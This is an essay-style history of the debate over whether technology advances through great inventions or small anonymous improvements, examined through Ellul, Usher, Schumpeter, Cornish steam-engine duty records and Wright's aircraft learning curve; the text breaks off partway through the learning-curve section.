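# Small anonymous improvements and great inventions in the growth of technology

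## The claim that technology grows by small anonymous steps, and its rivals

Technology improves both when somebody occasionally builds a device with no close forerunner and when people continually make existing devices a little cheaper, lighter or more reliable. Historians, economists and sociologists have disagreed since the eighteenth century over which contributes more to progress, and over how much credit individuals deserve. Much of their vocabulary comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. Brian Arthur (2007) recalls in *The structure of invention* that Schumpeter divided technological change into invention (the creation of a new technology), innovation (its commercial introduction) and diffusion (its spread). The economic historian Joel Mokyr later divided invention itself into macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions, which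 are the small steps that refine them.

By the 1920s there were two broad positions on how technology grows. The heroic theory of invention holds that technology advances mainly through the deliberate breakthroughs of exceptional individuals. Its opponents held what the economist Ralph Epstein called, in a 1926 article, theories of small increments. Matthieu Ballandonne's history of the debate, *On Geniuses and Heroes* (2017), reports that Epstein found the heroic theory mostly among biographers, and the incremental one among historians, psychologists and economists. Epstein listed the profit motive as a third theory, although it explains why people invent and has no bearing on how large their inventions are. People in the debate have continued to confuse questions like these.

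The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the incremental position its most sweeping form in *La Technique* (1954), translated into English in 1964. Most incrementalists were making a point about the history of machines. Ellul concluded from the same point that technology now grows without anyone deciding that it should.

### Ellul's argument in 1954

Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954) uses "technique" to mean all rationally developed methods, in any field, that aim at efficiency, so a filing system or a propaganda campaign is as much a technique as a lathe is. Ellul claimed, under the heading "Self-augmentation", that technique had reached a point where it progresses almost without decisive human intervention.

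Ellul argues that modern people are so sure of the value of technique that they look for improvements in every trade. Each improvement is minute, but together they form a mass of new conditions that permits a "decisive forward step". Once the conditions are ripe, the step is easy. It no longer depends on the vision of a Newton, and Ellul thinks it almost true that anyone who attacked the problem at that stage would solve it.

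Ellul accepts that technology sometimes leaps forward, and that an individual assembles the new data, adds some element that transforms the situation, and gives his name to the resulting machine. But he attributes the leap much more to the details that had accumulated beforehand than to the person who finished the job. This makes his thesis harder to test than it looks. If a historian showed that a machine's performance had doubled in a single jump, Ellul could answer that many forgotten adjustments had made the jump possible.

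Ellul offers thin evidence. He gives the steam engine two sentences, calls its many small alterations well known, and mentions no date, figure or engineer. In education, he says, initiators such as Decroly and Montessori gave a general direction, and thousands of teachers have improved the methods since. For factories, he points to the suggestion box, through which workers submit ideas for better machines, and which in his view serves to give them an interest in their work. These last two examples fit poorly with the idea that nobody directs technology's growth, since named founders set the direction in education and a manager had to put up the box and choose among the ideas. As further evidence, he says that the same inventions tend to appear in several countries at once.

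Ellul admits that the contributions of thousands of technicians seem to contradict the term self-augmentation, because they are human interventions. So he brings in a second consideration, an automatic growth that is "not calculated, desired, or chosen". One technique makes others possible, as the internal-combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Methods spread beyond their first purpose. Military staffs devised operational research to help with certain decisions, and others soon applied it to decisions of every kind. Techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve. Kitchen units grind household garbage into the sewers, the rivers fill with organic waste, and engineers must then find a way to put oxygen back into the water.

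Ellul draws two laws from this: technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to follow a geometric progression, because the more techniques exist, the more ways there are to combine them. He argues that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next. Human beings remain necessary, but anyone can do the job, "provided he is trained to it".

### What he added in 1977

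In *The Technological System* (1977), Ellul was more careful about human agency than he had been before. He wrote that everything happens *as if* the system grew by an internal force. People do act, but their surroundings turn whatever they do into technological growth. He also made a stronger claim about small steps, arguing that technology progresses far less by brilliant inventions than by thousands of small improvements. In his view, anyone who knows his own sector well can contribute them, even without intelligence or education, and technicians are interchangeable wherever the resources exist.

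In support, Ellul quotes Bela Gold, who wrote in 1973 that the great strides forward are nothing but the accumulated results of small, gradual improvements. After the quotation Ellul writes, "and anonymous ones, I must add!" Gold's sentence is about the size of the steps, not whether anyone knows who took them.

Ellul also changed his position when he adopted Gold's formula. In 1954 he held that small improvements prepared a leap that somebody then made. In 1977 he came close to saying that they are the leap, which he describes as a sum of small discoveries that people will consider extraordinary at a given moment. One can test the later claim by dividing a known gain into its parts and adding up the small ones. Testing the earlier claim requires showing that the leap could not have happened without the preparation, which adding up small gains cannot do.

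The later book also deals with organised research, which *The Technological Society* had passed over quickly. Ellul reports that American spending on research and development rose from 300 million dollars in 1946 to 25 billion in 1971, and he grants that governments and firms plan such work. His example is NASA's programme for the years after Apollo, whose planners, he says, questioned everything except whether to continue. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political thinker, had insisted that every technological development begins with a decision. Ellul replied that technology has already shaped the person who decides, and that the technical field determines the options.

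### Earlier and rival accounts

Long before, Adam Smith had written in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that common workmen originally invented a great part of the machines used in the trades with the finest division of labour. Each had one simple operation to perform and looked for an easier way of doing it. His example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string from the valve to a moving part so that he could go and play. Edwin Cannan, who edited the book in 1904, judged the story largely mythical. Smith also credited the makers of machines and "philosophers", people whose trade was to observe and who could therefore combine the powers of very dissimilar objects. Ellul's thousands of interchangeable improvers correspond only to Smith's workmen.

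Marx took up the point in a footnote to *Capital* (1867), where he proposed a critical history of technology. He wrote that no such history existed, but that one would show how little any eighteenth-century invention was the work of a single individual. He compared the subject with Darwin's account of how the organs of plants and animals formed.

The American sociologist Seabury Colum Gilfillan, who worked with the sociologist William Ogburn, made a similar claim. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn, places the two among the first academics to examine technological innovation extensively and systematically. In 1935 Gilfillan published a case study, *Inventing the Ship*, and a theoretical companion, *The Sociology of Invention*, whose first principle is that an invention is an evolution rather than a series of creations. He scorned the American habit of naming Robert Fulton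 as the inventor of the steamboat. Gilfillan wrote that Fulton was neither the first nor the last to improve it, and that the steamship was never invented, because people are still inventing it. Fulton made money with his boat, the *Clermont*, and others saw the profit and followed, so progress, which had been slow, became rapid.

Gilfillan, the leading incrementalist of his generation, denied that any one inventor was necessary, but he did not think that just anyone could invent. Ballandonne collects passages in which Gilfillan calls Fulton a most brilliant inventor and says that technical progress owes a great debt to genius, and traces them to the eugenic and elitist outlook he shared with Schumpeter. He also thought that small steps were not enough. In *Invention and the Patent System*, a report for the United States Congress, Gilfillan (1964) described "basic new starts" such as television,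 the helicopter and jet propulsion as a most valuable and neglected kind of invention. He wanted special support for starting them, because they take so long to develop that a seventeen-year patent expires before it can reward the people who began them.

Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian at Harvard, offered the most careful account of how small and large steps fit together. In his essay *Technical Change and Capital Formation*, Usher (1955) separates acts of skill from acts of insight. An act of skill may contain some novelty, but it lies within the capacity of a trained person, who can perform it at will. An act of insight produces a new organisation of earlier knowledge, and nobody can summon one to order. Invention then proceeds in four steps:

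1. Somebody perceives that an existing pattern is unsatisfactory.
2. Circumstances, or deliberate experiments, bring together the elements of a solution (Usher calls this the setting of the stage).
3. The primary act of insight occurs.
4. Critical revision and development follow, in which minor insights and highly skilled work are closely interwoven.

What the public calls an invention is a cumulative synthesis of many such sequences, whose items were originally independent. Usher therefore called the search for a unique inventor "naïve and ill grounded". Some writers, for instance, credit Galileo with the pendulum clock because he grasped the principle, but nobody completed a clock movement based on it in his lifetime, and the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens did the explicit work. Usher's example of the fourth step is the American engineer Frank Sprague, who signed contracts for an electric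 trolley system in Richmond, Virginia, and for a system to control several rapid-transit cars together, first installed in Chicago. Sprague had made the substantive inventions before he signed, but he missed both deadlines, partly because of illness and partly because mechanical problems required ordinary but difficult engineering.

Ellul and Usher agree that the steps are numerous and mostly small, and that the public forgets most of them. They disagree about who can take them. Usher held that only superior persons, in special combinations of circumstances, achieve the insight an invention needs, and that even the highest-level acts of skill are possible only for a few. In Usher's terms, Ellul's "anyone" means that technology can now advance by ordinary acts of skill alone. Usher thought such acts became more important as a technique developed, which gives Ellul some support in mature industries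 but not at the start of new ones.

Schumpeter is the usual representative of the opposite view. He held that economic development comes in jumps and is the work of entrepreneurs, whom he defined as the people who carry out new combinations. In *The Theory of Economic Development* he wrote that you can add as many mail coaches as you please and "you will never get a railway thereby". He left gradual changes, such as a small shop growing into a great department store through countless small steps, to the ordinary economics of adjustment.

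Yet Schumpeter was closer to Gilfillan than his mail-coach example suggests. In a 1935 letter, which Ballandonne prints, he told Gilfillan that he saw no contradiction between their views. Just as electric energy accumulates continuously but discharges as lightning, the conditions for an innovation may build up steadily while the innovation itself arrives all at once. Ellul's picture of 1954 is almost exactly the same, but he gave the credit to the gradual accumulation, while Schumpeter was interested in the sudden change and the leader who brings it about. Schumpeter also expected the leader's part to shrink. In 1928 he wrote that progress in an economy of very large firms becomes "automatised", and in 1942 that bureau and committee work tends to replace individual action.

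John Jewkes, an economist at Oxford, set out to check whether that had happened. His article *The Sources of Invention* (1958), reprinted by the American free-market foundation FEE, reports a study of about sixty twentieth-century inventions, from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener. He classed more than half as individual invention, meaning that much of the pioneering work came from people working on their own account or in institutions, such as universities, that left them free to follow their own ideas. The gyrocompass came from a young man who was neither a scientist nor a sailor, and two musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film.

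The result counts against Ellul's remark that it is no longer the man of genius who discovers something, but it weakens the rest of his case less. Jewkes chose important inventions and studied only their early, radical stage, so his list cannot show how much of any gain came from later improvements. Inventors who worked alone may also have been replaceable.

### Four questions in one

Much of this disagreement goes away if we ask four questions separately: how large a step was, whether anyone knows who took it, whether somebody set out to find it, and whether it would have come at about the same time without that person. Ellul writes as if the answers went together, with small steps taken by unknown people whom no one directed and whom others could have replaced. The heroic theory groups the opposite answers together. The inventions in Jewkes's survey do not consistently follow either pattern.

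The jet engine was a large step, pursued deliberately by inventors whose names are in the history books. But men in Britain and Germany invented it almost simultaneously, so neither country's inventor was indispensable. Polyethylene was also a large step, but chemists at the British company ICI found it by accident during some very broad studies. The transistor, from the Bell Telephone Laboratories, comes nearer than most of the sixty inventions to research directed at a result fixed in advance. An organisation with a large laboratory may thus make a major invention by plan or by luck.

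Small steps can also be requested by someone and credited to a known person. When a worker puts a minor improvement in the suggestion box, the firm has asked for it, and the paymaster who hands out the reward knows whose it was, though the outside world does not. A claim that a step was anonymous therefore needs to say to whom, since a name that the workshop knew and the historian lost is no evidence that nobody was in charge. Fulton is the reverse case, because his name is famous even though Gilfillan denied that he had made the great step schoolbooks credit to him.

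Fame is also a poor guide to who was indispensable. Usher remarked that professional engineers know of many inventions and insights in the history of the steam engine that the lay public ignores entirely. Some of the people behind them may have been very hard to replace. If a step's author is unknown, that is evidence about what people recorded. Showing that someone else would soon have taken the same step requires separate evidence, such as a rival who was close behind.

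### From anonymity to growth that nobody decides

Ellul needs the four answers to agree because his conclusion rests on them. If improvements are tiny, no single one changes the course of technology. If anyone with training could have made them, no particular person's choice matters. And if everyone works on some narrow problem without a view of the whole, the direction of the whole is a by-product of their efforts. He concludes that the evolution of technique has become purely causal and serves no end. In his foreword, Merton put the thesis more plainly, saying that technique produces its effects without plan and that no one wills it.

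The argument is weak where it infers from small steps and replaceable improvers that nobody controls the direction of technology. Suppose a manufacturer tells a thousand engineers to cut an engine's fuel consumption and ignore its noise. Any one of them could leave without consequence, and history will record none of their names, but the engines will still come out frugal and loud because the manufacturer chose that goal. Whoever sets the target, pays for the work and picks which changes to keep can firmly control a technology that grows by small steps taken by replaceable people.

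Ellul answers, as he did to de Jouvenel, that such choosers only pick among options that technology presents to them. He supports this in *The Technological System* by comparing technology to a market. Nobody sets out to create a market. It results from countless separate supplies and demands, obeys its own laws, and only later acquires bodies that regulate it. In his view, research organisations are to technology what those bodies are to the market.

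The comparison is a good one, but it helps Ellul's critics at least as much as it helps him. No one designs the price of bread, yet governments have taxed bread, capped its price and rationed it. People can still alter an outcome that nobody planned. Ellul also treats a decision to fund research as the system's own doing, and when a government cuts the funds, he replies that the growth will resume in some other field. Because his thesis fits both outcomes, no single case can refute it. A narrower version can be tested by asking whether identifiable people, by choosing differently, have changed which technologies improved and how fast.

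### Measuring a step: the log share

The question of size at least has a numerical answer if the gains multiply, as most technical gains do. A change that saves a tenth of the fuel saves a tenth of whatever the machine was burning at the time. Simple subtraction is therefore misleading, as an invented example shows.

A brickworks fires 100 bricks with each load of coal. The owner rebuilds the kiln with a new kind of flue, which doubles output to 200. Over the following years the workers make five minor changes, such as a tighter door and a better way of stacking, each of which adds 10 per cent. Together these multiply output by about 1.61 (1.1 to the fifth power), to roughly 322 bricks per load.

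The flue added 100 bricks and the minor changes added 122, so the workers seem to have contributed 55 per cent of the gain. If the same changes had come in the opposite order, the minor ones would have raised the kiln's output from 100 to 161 and the flue would have doubled that to 322, reducing the workers' share to 27 per cent.

Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. The log share of a step is the logarithm of its own factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor:

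log share of a step = log(factor of the step) ÷ log(total factor)

The total factor here is 2 × 1.61, or 3.22. The flue's share is log 2 ÷ log 3.22, or 59 per cent, and the five minor changes together account for 41 per cent, about 8 per cent each. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, and they are the same whichever order the changes come in and whichever base of logarithm is used. On this scale, a little over seven improvements of 10 per cent equal one doubling.

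The measure divides up a gain but does not trace which steps made others possible, so it does not test Ellul's claim of 1954 that small things prepare the large one. If the new flue would have cracked without the workers' tighter door, the door still gets only 8 per cent. The measure also needs a figure for performance before the step, which is easy to find for a better kiln but much harder for the first machine of its kind. Schumpeter's railway, for example, can be compared with the mail coach on speed or on cost per mile, and the two comparisons give different factors.

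The result also depends on how the changes are divided into steps. An accountant who records the five minor changes as a single item, "kiln improvements", turns five steps of 8 per cent into one of 41. Someone who looks more closely at the flue may find that it too was the product of a dozen trials.

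## The steam engine, from Watt to the Cornish mines

Ellul called the steam engine's many small alterations well known but gave no figures for them. Figures exist because the engine's first customers were mine owners, who used it to pump water out of their mines and had to pay for the coal. They judged an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. An engine with a duty of 10 million could lift 100,000 pounds of water 100 feet on one bushel. James Watt introduced the measure, and later writers converted the results of older trials into it.

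### Newcomen's engine and Smeaton's trials

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, had a pumping engine working by 1712. As the economic historian Nuvolari (2004) explains in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, the engine was powered by atmospheric pressure rather than by the push of the steam. A boiler filled a cylinder with steam at atmospheric pressure while the weight of the pump rods, hanging from the far end of a rocking beam, pulled the piston up. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which lifted the pump rods. Fresh steam blew the water and air out of the cylinder, and the cycle began again.

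The cold jet made the engine wasteful because it chilled the cylinder along with the steam, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall got their coal by sea from Wales, and the cost of fuel could use up their profits. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) put the coal bill of every large engine at £3,000 a year.

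Cornish engineers had every reason to look for small savings, and Pole lists their attempts. They made the fireplace smaller and then larger again, led the flames round the boiler in a spiral, ran them through the water in tubes, and tried boilers of granite. Pole judged all these attempts failures and thought the engine was nearly as perfect by 1720 as it would be for another half century. Meanwhile, founders learned to cast cylinders in iron instead of brass, which made engines cheaper and allowed bigger ones. After fifty years of tinkering by practical men, engines were cheaper but wasted about as much heat as before.

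John Smeaton, a civil engineer, took up the problem in about 1767. In 1769 he calculated the duty of fifteen engines around Newcastle, which averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million. He also built a small model engine and varied its parts one at a time until he found the best combination, as Nuvolari (2001) recounts in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. The full-sized engine he built near Newcastle in 1772 reached 9.45 million.

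That is 69 per cent better than the average of the fifteen engines and 27 per cent better than the best of them. Pole put the improvement at nearly 50 per cent, and could find nothing new that Smeaton had added to the machine, only better proportions. Smeaton's work is about the closest example of Ellul's growth by detail in the early history of the engine, but it was done by one well-known man, deliberately and methodically.

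### Watt's condenser and Watt's patent

Whatever the engine's proportions, its cylinder had to be hot to receive the steam and cold to condense it. Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, patented a way round this in 1769. He connected the cylinder to a second vessel, the separate condenser, which he kept cold and free of air. The steam rushed into it and condensed there, so the cylinder could stay hot. In 1776 he obtained a duty of 21.6 million. Smeaton concluded from his own trials that Watt's engines did on average twice the work of his own improved engines. Pole reports that Smeaton asked for permission to fit the separate condenser to engines he had already built.

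Even Watt's separate condenser built on earlier designs. In 1690 Denis Papin, a French Huguenot working in England and Germany, had described an apparatus in which a single vessel served as boiler, cylinder and condenser. Newcomen's design made the boiler a separate vessel, and Watt's did the same for the condenser. Nuvolari interprets the engine's whole early history as a gradual separation of functions into different parts. Engineers worked with Newcomen's engine for more than fifty years before anyone separated the condenser, which suggests that the step was less obvious than this sequence makes it look.

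Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and he and his partner, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, charged Cornish mine owners a yearly premium of one third of the coal saved compared with a Newcomen engine. The two sides therefore had to put a money value on Watt's share of the gain. Their standard was two old engines at the Poldice mine, with a duty of 7.04 million. Pole points out that this standard left out the 40 or 50 per cent improvement that Smeaton had made, and the mine owners later complained about it. With Smeaton's 9.45 million as the standard, the premium on an engine of 21.6 million would have been about 38 per cent smaller.

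Boulton and Watt also refused to license their patent to engineers who wanted to build on it. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower had patented an engine that used its steam in two cylinders, one after the other, and he spent years trying to develop it against Boulton and Watt's opposition. Other Cornish engineers put up "pirate" engines, and the mine owners fought Watt's patent in court until they lost in 1799. Nuvolari concludes that the patent greatly hindered improvements in steam power.

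The duty figures partly fit that view. In 1798 an engine at the Herland mine reached 27 million, and Watt, who went to see it, called it perfect and expected no further improvement. But the end of the patent was not enough to restart improvement. The mine owners were glad to be rid of the premiums and neglected their engines for the next ten years. In 1812, the twenty-one engines with records at the time averaged 19.3 million, no better than Watt's engines in the county had averaged in 1793.

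### Lean's Engine Reporter and high-pressure steam

In 1811 a group of mine captains, as Cornwall called its mine managers, decided to publish the performance of their engines every month. They appointed Joel Lean, one of the captains, to collect the figures, and his family carried on *Lean's Engine Reporter* after his death. It ran until 1904. For each engine the Reporter gave the load on the piston, the coal burned, the number and length of the strokes, the size of the cylinder and the duty. The captains wanted to spread the best practice quickly and to make the engineers compete.

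The effect on some existing engines was large. The engine Boulton and Watt had built at the Stray Park mine had a duty of 16 million when Lean first reported on it. Three years later it averaged 32 million over twelve months, more than Watt had thought possible. Part of that gain must have been recovery from neglect, which shows how much duty depended on the care an engine got. The same is true of Smeaton's fifteen Newcastle engines, the best of which did 2.3 times the work of the worst.

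The principle of the engine changed at almost the same time. In 1811 or 1812 Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built an engine at the Wheal Prosper mine that used steam at about 100 pounds per square inch. The valve closed after only a small part of the stroke, and the trapped steam kept pushing as it expanded. The steam then went to a condenser, as in Watt's engine. In a letter reprinted by Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, Trevithick claimed a duty of 40 million, which he said was nearly double that of any other engine in the county. He did not patent the engine, and its layout became the standard one.

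Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall from a London brewery in 1812 with a rival engine design, in which high-pressure steam expanded in two cylinders in turn. He held a patent and asked for a share of the fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had done. Most mine owners waited until the patent expired in 1818 to buy his engine. Woolf invented a better valve in 1823 but did not patent it, according to Nuvolari in *Data for engineering design*.

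Nobody could yet explain why high-pressure steam saved so much coal, because the theory of heat that explains it came only in the 1850s. Engineers worked from the published figures, changed a detail in the next engine and observed the result. For the years after 1821, Pole describes higher pressures, an earlier cut-off of the steam, larger boiler surfaces, smaller losses in the pump work and "the most scrupulous care" against wasted heat. The average duty of the reported engines rose from 28.7 million in 1820 to 43.3 million in 1830 and 48.7 million in 1838.

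### The log share of each stage

The table below lists the best engine at each stage, from the best of Smeaton's fifteen to the best Cornish engine of 1835. The last column gives each stage's log share of the total factor of 12.3.

| Stage | Duty (millions) | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Newcomen engine near Newcastle, 1769 | 7.44 | | |
| Smeaton's proportions, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.27 | 10% |
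| Watt's engine with separate condenser, 1776 | 21.6 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Watt's later refinements, 1798 | 27.0 | 1.25 | 9% |
| Trevithick's high-pressure engine, 1811–12 | 40.0 | 1.48 | 16% |
| Later Cornish adjustments, 1835 | 91.7 | 2.29 | 33% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. If the condenser and the high-pressure engine count as the large steps, they account for about 49 per cent of the gain, and the refinements by Smeaton, Watt and the Cornish engineers for about 51 per cent. Pole wrote in 1844 that the best engines had by then passed 100 million, which would raise the share in the last row to about 35 per cent.

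Figures for the average engine support the same conclusion. Pole put the average duty of the old atmospheric engines in Cornwall at 7 million. Watt's engines there averaged 19.6 million in 1793, and all reported engines averaged 48.7 million in 1838. On a logarithmic scale, the period up to 1793 accounts for 53 per cent of the rise and the Cornish period for 47 per cent.

Several things could change these figures. Watt's engine of 1776 differed from Smeaton's in more than the condenser, and some accounts put his first engines at 18 million, which would cut the condenser's share to 26 per cent and raise that of Watt's refinements to 16. Trevithick's 40 million is his own claim, and the best engine in the Reporter did not pass that figure until 1817. Sources also differ on the bushel. Nuvolari gives it as 84 pounds of coal, while Molesworth, in *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for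 Civil and Mechanical Engineers*, gives 94. If engineers had switched from the lighter bushel to the heavier one, that alone would account for 4 or 5 per cent of the total gain. The series also starts with Newcomen's engine already built, so it leaves out his contribution and overstates the share of small improvements.

The gain in the last row was also uneven. Between 1817 and 1826 the duty of the best engine in the Reporter rose only from 41.6 to 45.2 million. In the next two years it jumped to 76.8 million, which is 21 per cent of the entire gain since 1769. In 1826 Samuel Grose, a Cornish engineer, introduced lagging, a system of wrapping the hot parts of the engine to keep the heat in. The dates fit, but other engineers were making changes at the time, so the jump may not be all his. Insulating an engine takes no new principle, and a list of great inventions would leave it out. If Grose's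 lagging was behind most of that jump, it did more for the best engine's duty than Trevithick's high-pressure steam did in 1812.

### Why the mine owners shared their results

The economist Robert Allen named this kind of progress collective invention in a 1983 article on the iron industry of Cleveland in north-east England. In his model, a firm builds a blast furnace slightly taller or hotter than the last one. If it is cheaper to run, its engineers say so in journals, at society meetings and to visitors, and nobody patents the change. The next firm to build goes a little further in the same direction. Between 1850 and 1875 Cleveland's furnaces grew taller and their blast hotter in small, regular steps, and fuel consumption fell. The firms spent little on research itself. Each new furnace, which they needed anyway, also served as an experiment, so the pace of learning roughly followed the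 pace of building.

Nuvolari found the same pattern in Cornwall, where duty rose fastest while copper mining was expanding and average duty slowly declined after the mines went into recession in the 1850s. He offers three reasons why competing mines shared their results. Engineers had no theory to design from and could learn only from existing engines, so they had much to gain from knowing about all of them. Investors bought shares in several mines, so they cared more about the district's coal bill than about keeping one mine ahead. The mines hired engineers job by job, so good engineers had reason to want their results published. The quarrel with Boulton and Watt had also left the county hostile to patents. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent in the period up to 1812 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852. James Sims patented a compound engine in 1841 that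 became the second-best performer in the Reporter, but other mines avoided it.

It is harder than Nuvolari suggests to tell how much of the rise in duty came from sharing. The Reporter and Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of each other, so the acceleration he credits to published figures could owe as much to high-pressure steam. Expensive coal also encouraged efficiency throughout the period. There is no comparable mining district that had the new engine but not the Reporter.

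Engine owners in other districts could read the figures but mostly did not act on them. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer argued before the Institution of Civil Engineers that nature limited a steam engine to a duty of 44 million, although the best Cornish engine averaged 84 million that year. Owners in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, kept Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s. French manufacturers, for whom coal was expensive, made Woolf's design their standard in the 1820s. These differences count against Ellul's claim that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next. Owners in Cornwall, Lancashire and France had much the same engines to choose from but chose differently for thirty years, largely because they paid different prices for coal.

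### Whether the small steps were anonymous

The Reporter printed the engineers' names beside their engines, so every mine owner in the county could see each month whose engine was doing well. John Taylor, a leading mine entrepreneur, defended the practice in 1830. He wrote that since people who improved the engines no longer made money from doing so, it was fair that they should at least "have credit of their skill and exertion". Some of these reputations lasted. According to Streetguide's *Austen's 80-inch pumping engine house on Fowey Consols*, William West designed the engine for which a record duty of 125 million was claimed in a 24-hour trial in 1835, a figure that was fiercely disputed.

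The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855 on the model of the Reporter, listed firms by number and named them only if they agreed, so an engineer could not have made his reputation through its books. The association attracted only a small part of the district's steam users, though the missing names may have had little to do with this, since its main business was boiler safety.

Yet knowing whose engine did well does not tell us who first thought of each change in it. Pole, who knew the county's engines as well as anyone, wrote in 1844 that the improvements had come so gradually that it was hard to say "when, how, or by whom" they had been made. In the 1930s, one of the first historians of the Cornish engine credited them to the whole school of Cornish engineers. Ellul's word "anonymous" therefore fits the individual alterations but not the engineers, whose employers knew them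 by name, picked them for their results and paid them.

### Macroinvention and microinvention

Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that microinventions run into diminishing returns unless a macroinvention creates new opportunities for them. The steam engine is good evidence for this. Cornish engineers could do little with Newcomen's engine before Smeaton, whose careful trials raised its duty to 9.45 million and not much further. Watt's low-pressure engine levelled off at about 27 million. The best Cornish engines varied between 84 and 92 million from 1834 to 1838 with no clear trend, and Nuvolari dates the onset of diminishing returns in Cornwall to about 1846. The first two plateaus ended when somebody changed the engine's working principle.

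The reply is that a macroinvention is worth little until people have refined it. Nuvolari, following the historian of technology Nathan Rosenberg, points out that new technologies usually first appear in a rudimentary form. Watt patented the condenser in 1769 and needed seven more years to get 21.6 million out of it. Trevithick's engine did less than half the work of the engines his successors built on the same plan. David Landes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, thought the small anonymous gains were "probably more important in the long run" than the famous inventions. Mokyr would accept most of this, since he treats the two kinds of invention as complements. The near-even split in the table fits his view better than Ellul's or the biographers'.

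Expansive working is harder to classify as either a small improvement or a great invention. Watt used it in the 1780s and calculated that it would raise the duty of his engines from about 20 million to 26 million. According to Grace's Guide, Thomas Lean, who later went through the records for the British Association, found no sign that any engine had reached that figure. Expansive working improved performance only a little with Watt's low-pressure steam, but a great deal with Trevithick's high-pressure steam. Trevithick's step was large partly because it made an existing small improvement much more effective, which is roughly what Ellul meant in 1954 when he said that details prepare the leap.

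### How Watt became a hero

While the Cornish engineers were tripling the best duty that Watt had achieved, Britain was turning Watt into a national hero. Christine MacLeod's *Heroes of Invention* (2007) describes this change in his reputation. Many people in the eighteenth century had distrusted inventors as schemers and monopolists, and the Cornish mine owners had certainly seen Watt that way. In 1824, five years after his death, the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a meeting in London to raise money for a monument to him, and a colossal statue by Francis Chantrey was put up in Westminster Abbey. MacLeod attributes the campaign largely to politics. Manufacturers and reformers wanted the country to honour industry as well as its admirals and generals, and Watt was their best candidate.

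Historians have suggested that Watt's preference for low pressure carried such authority that it helped keep British manufacturers away from the Cornish engine. The Cornish themselves came to think better of him. In his 1844 book, Pole wrote of "the immortal James Watt" but could not say who had doubled the duty of the best engines since 1821.

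## Aircraft and Liberty ships: costs that fall with every doubling of output

In Cornwall, *Lean's Engine Reporter* showed which engineer was responsible for each result. American aircraft makers of the 1930s kept simpler records of how many aeroplanes of a type they had built and how much labour each had taken. From those two figures they could forecast the cost of the next aeroplane fairly well, without knowing who had improved anything or how. Economists later used this regularity as their main numerical evidence that industries improve through ordinary work, without inventors.

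### Wright's curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by the same percentage every time the number built doubled. He plotted the cost of each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence and got a falling curve that gradually flattened. On logarithmic scales the curve looked straight, because the percentage fall was constant. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, Wright seems to have been thinking of mass-produced cars and the dream of a family aeroplane.

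This is the experience curve, also known as the learning curve or Wright's law. As a formula:

cost of unit x = cost of the first unit × x^(−b)

The exponent b sets how steep the fall is. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate, the fraction of the cost that disappears at each doubling, is therefore:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Wright found a learning rate of about 20 per cent, which corresponds to a b of 0.322. The industry called the curve the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", because each doubling of output reduces the cost to 80 per cent of its previous level, and also the "Minus One-third Curve", after the approximate exponent. *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND Corporation study, examined how reliable the curve was.

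Suppose the first aeroplane of a new type takes 100,000 hours of labour and the factory follows an 80 per cent curve.

| Aeroplane | Hours of labour | Saved since the row above | Saved per extra aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 | | |
| 2nd | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 8th | 51,200 | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| 16th | 40,960 | 10,240 | 1,280 |
| 32nd | 32,768 | 8,192 | 512 |
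| 64th | 26,214 | 6,554 | 205 |
| 128th | 20,972 | 5,243 | 82 |

Each doubling cuts labour by the same percentage, but the hours saved shrink quickly. Between the 64th and the 128th aeroplane, each one takes on average about a third of one per cent less labour than the one before. The 1,024th, ten doublings from the start, takes 10,737 hours. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling accounts for 10 per cent of the total fall, so the factory is halfway by the 32nd aeroplane and needs another 992 to cover the other half. In hours, it has made about three quarters of the saving by the 32nd.

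Wright gave four causes for the fall. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes interrupted them. The factory could spread the time spent setting up machines over more aeroplanes. As it added tools and standard procedures, it could also use less-skilled workers. Mishina points out that this list matches almost exactly Adam Smith's reasons for the huge output of pin factories that divided the work among many hands. Smith, however, attributed the gain to scale, meaning how many pins the factory made in a day, whereas people who use Wright's curve attribute it to how many aeroplanes the factory has ever made.

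Wright may not have cared much about the difference between cumulative output and the rate of production. He labelled the horizontal axis N, for the aeroplane's number in the sequence. He had little choice, because factories built too few aeroplanes for a monthly rate to mean much. One of his series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40.

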